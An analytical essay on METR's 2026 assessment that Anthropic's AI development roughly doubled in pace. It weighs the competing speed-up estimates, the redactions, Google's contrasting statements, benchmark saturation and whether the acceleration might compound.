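
On 5 November 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

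People have called several quite different things a speed-up, and the figures vary accordingly:

| What people measured or estimated at Anthropic | Times faster or more |
|---|---|
| How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model | about 12 |
| Code added per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| A researcher's total output, inferred from the amount of code | more than 2 |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 |
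| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the first figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a similar complaint about a survey on another model, and asked what the question was and how long people spent answering it. The 2016 survey of AI researchers had shown how much such details can change answers.

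Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made the estimate in the third row using standard economic models and assuming that each line of code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if researchers produce twice as much, models won't necessarily improve twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

The benchmark figure of 1.9 is the most relevant, but it is uncertain too. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the test questions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability. That would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean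 that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest.

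Earlier commentators had considered the same explanations when Anthropic's model Mythos Preview scored above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed a fluke, an unusual increase in computing power and help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, also suspected computing power and warned that the gain might be temporary. METR later confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Todd's list has held up well, particularly his remark that Anthropic may have been catching up.

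The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It mentioned only further down that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks, though it also described the other doubts fairly there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave a range of 1.3 to 3 and called it a confidence interval, but METR had said only that figures near those two would not surprise it. Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is probably the best short reading of the assessment. It covered the alternative estimates, the missing evidence and the restriction to clear tasks in three paragraphs, and still concluded that the finding was significant.

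METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions kept readers from checking the assessment's central claim themselves, so they had to rely on METR's judgment.

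In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up due to AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording was therefore literally consistent with the private estimate, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

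The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Four days later, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra was right that Anthropic met its own threshold, which counts expected as well as observed progress, but the filing does not confirm that the pace had already doubled.

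Google gave a different account of its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

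Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve AI had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 models (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. The two statements could both be true if AI saved researchers a lot of effort without yet changing the long-run trend, or if it mattered more for the later releases. But they give quite different impressions, and Kavukcuoglu had overstated what the Atari player could do in 2015.

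By December 2026 it was settled that AI did much of the programming at both companies and that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen faster than before. It was still an open question how large the acceleration was, how much of it was due to AI, and how it affected less clearly defined work.

### What has changed since 2012

The ImageNet organisers scored every team, whereas companies now often test their own models and announce the scores along with the product. *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that OpenAI's model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for an earlier model. The figures may be accurate, but OpenAI chose which tests to show and how to run them. There is some precedent for this, since Google also announced its own cat result.

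Laboratories also use models that the public cannot. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first professional win secret for more than three months, but in 2026 such delays are routine. METR dated Anthropic's models from when most of the company's employees could first use them, because some models were never released. METR worked from scores and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

ImageNet remained a useful test for about five years after AlexNet. When GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space. Tests with scores this close to the maximum cannot show how much better the next model is, which also makes it harder to measure whether AI progress is accelerating. METR noted that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were approaching the maximum.

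New tests may have faults of their own. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised Epoch's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four provided too little information to judge. An overall score can also hide uneven ability. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's combined index when it came out, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scored three points higher on programming.

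But outsiders can now examine some of the companies' internal evidence. No outside group spent eleven weeks with Google's records before reporters wrote about the cat network. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, rejected the company's earlier risk report as inadequately supported in its May review.

Its independence has limits, however. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and could redact the report, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during the discussions. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed all of this, which makes its findings easier to weigh, but some evidence is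 still missing.

### Whether the old lessons still apply

Cotra and Mowshowitz give a reason to distrust any lesson drawn from earlier rates of progress. Between 2012 and 2016, people designed the networks, and a better image classifier did not help anyone invent the next one. If each model now speeds up work on its successor, progress will keep getting faster. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

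A hypothetical example shows how much that condition matters. If progress runs at twice its old rate for three years, the field gains six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate instead doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old rate, the field gains fourteen years' worth. Both cases look the same in the first year, so we cannot tell which is under way from evidence that the pace has doubled once.

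METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. Compounding is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence for it is about a year of faster progress, measured mainly at one company with one index. AI Impacts had similarly little data when it measured AlexNet's jump against a trend based on only two earlier contests.

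Earlier forecasters also underestimated progress. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to succeed in the Putnam contest 25 years later than it did, and the superforecasters of 2022 almost ruled out the olympiad result. Someone who dismisses a forecast because the progress it predicts seems too fast may be making the same mistake.

If Cotra is right, waiting for more evidence is more dangerous now than it was in 2012. Researchers who waited then lost little, because R-CNN answered the main question about AlexNet within thirteen months. If progress compounds, thirteen months may be too long, particularly when the best evidence is redacted. That is a reason to get evidence to outsiders sooner, but it doesn't make one year's trend any more reliable. By November 2027, enough time will have passed to check Cotra's extrapolation.
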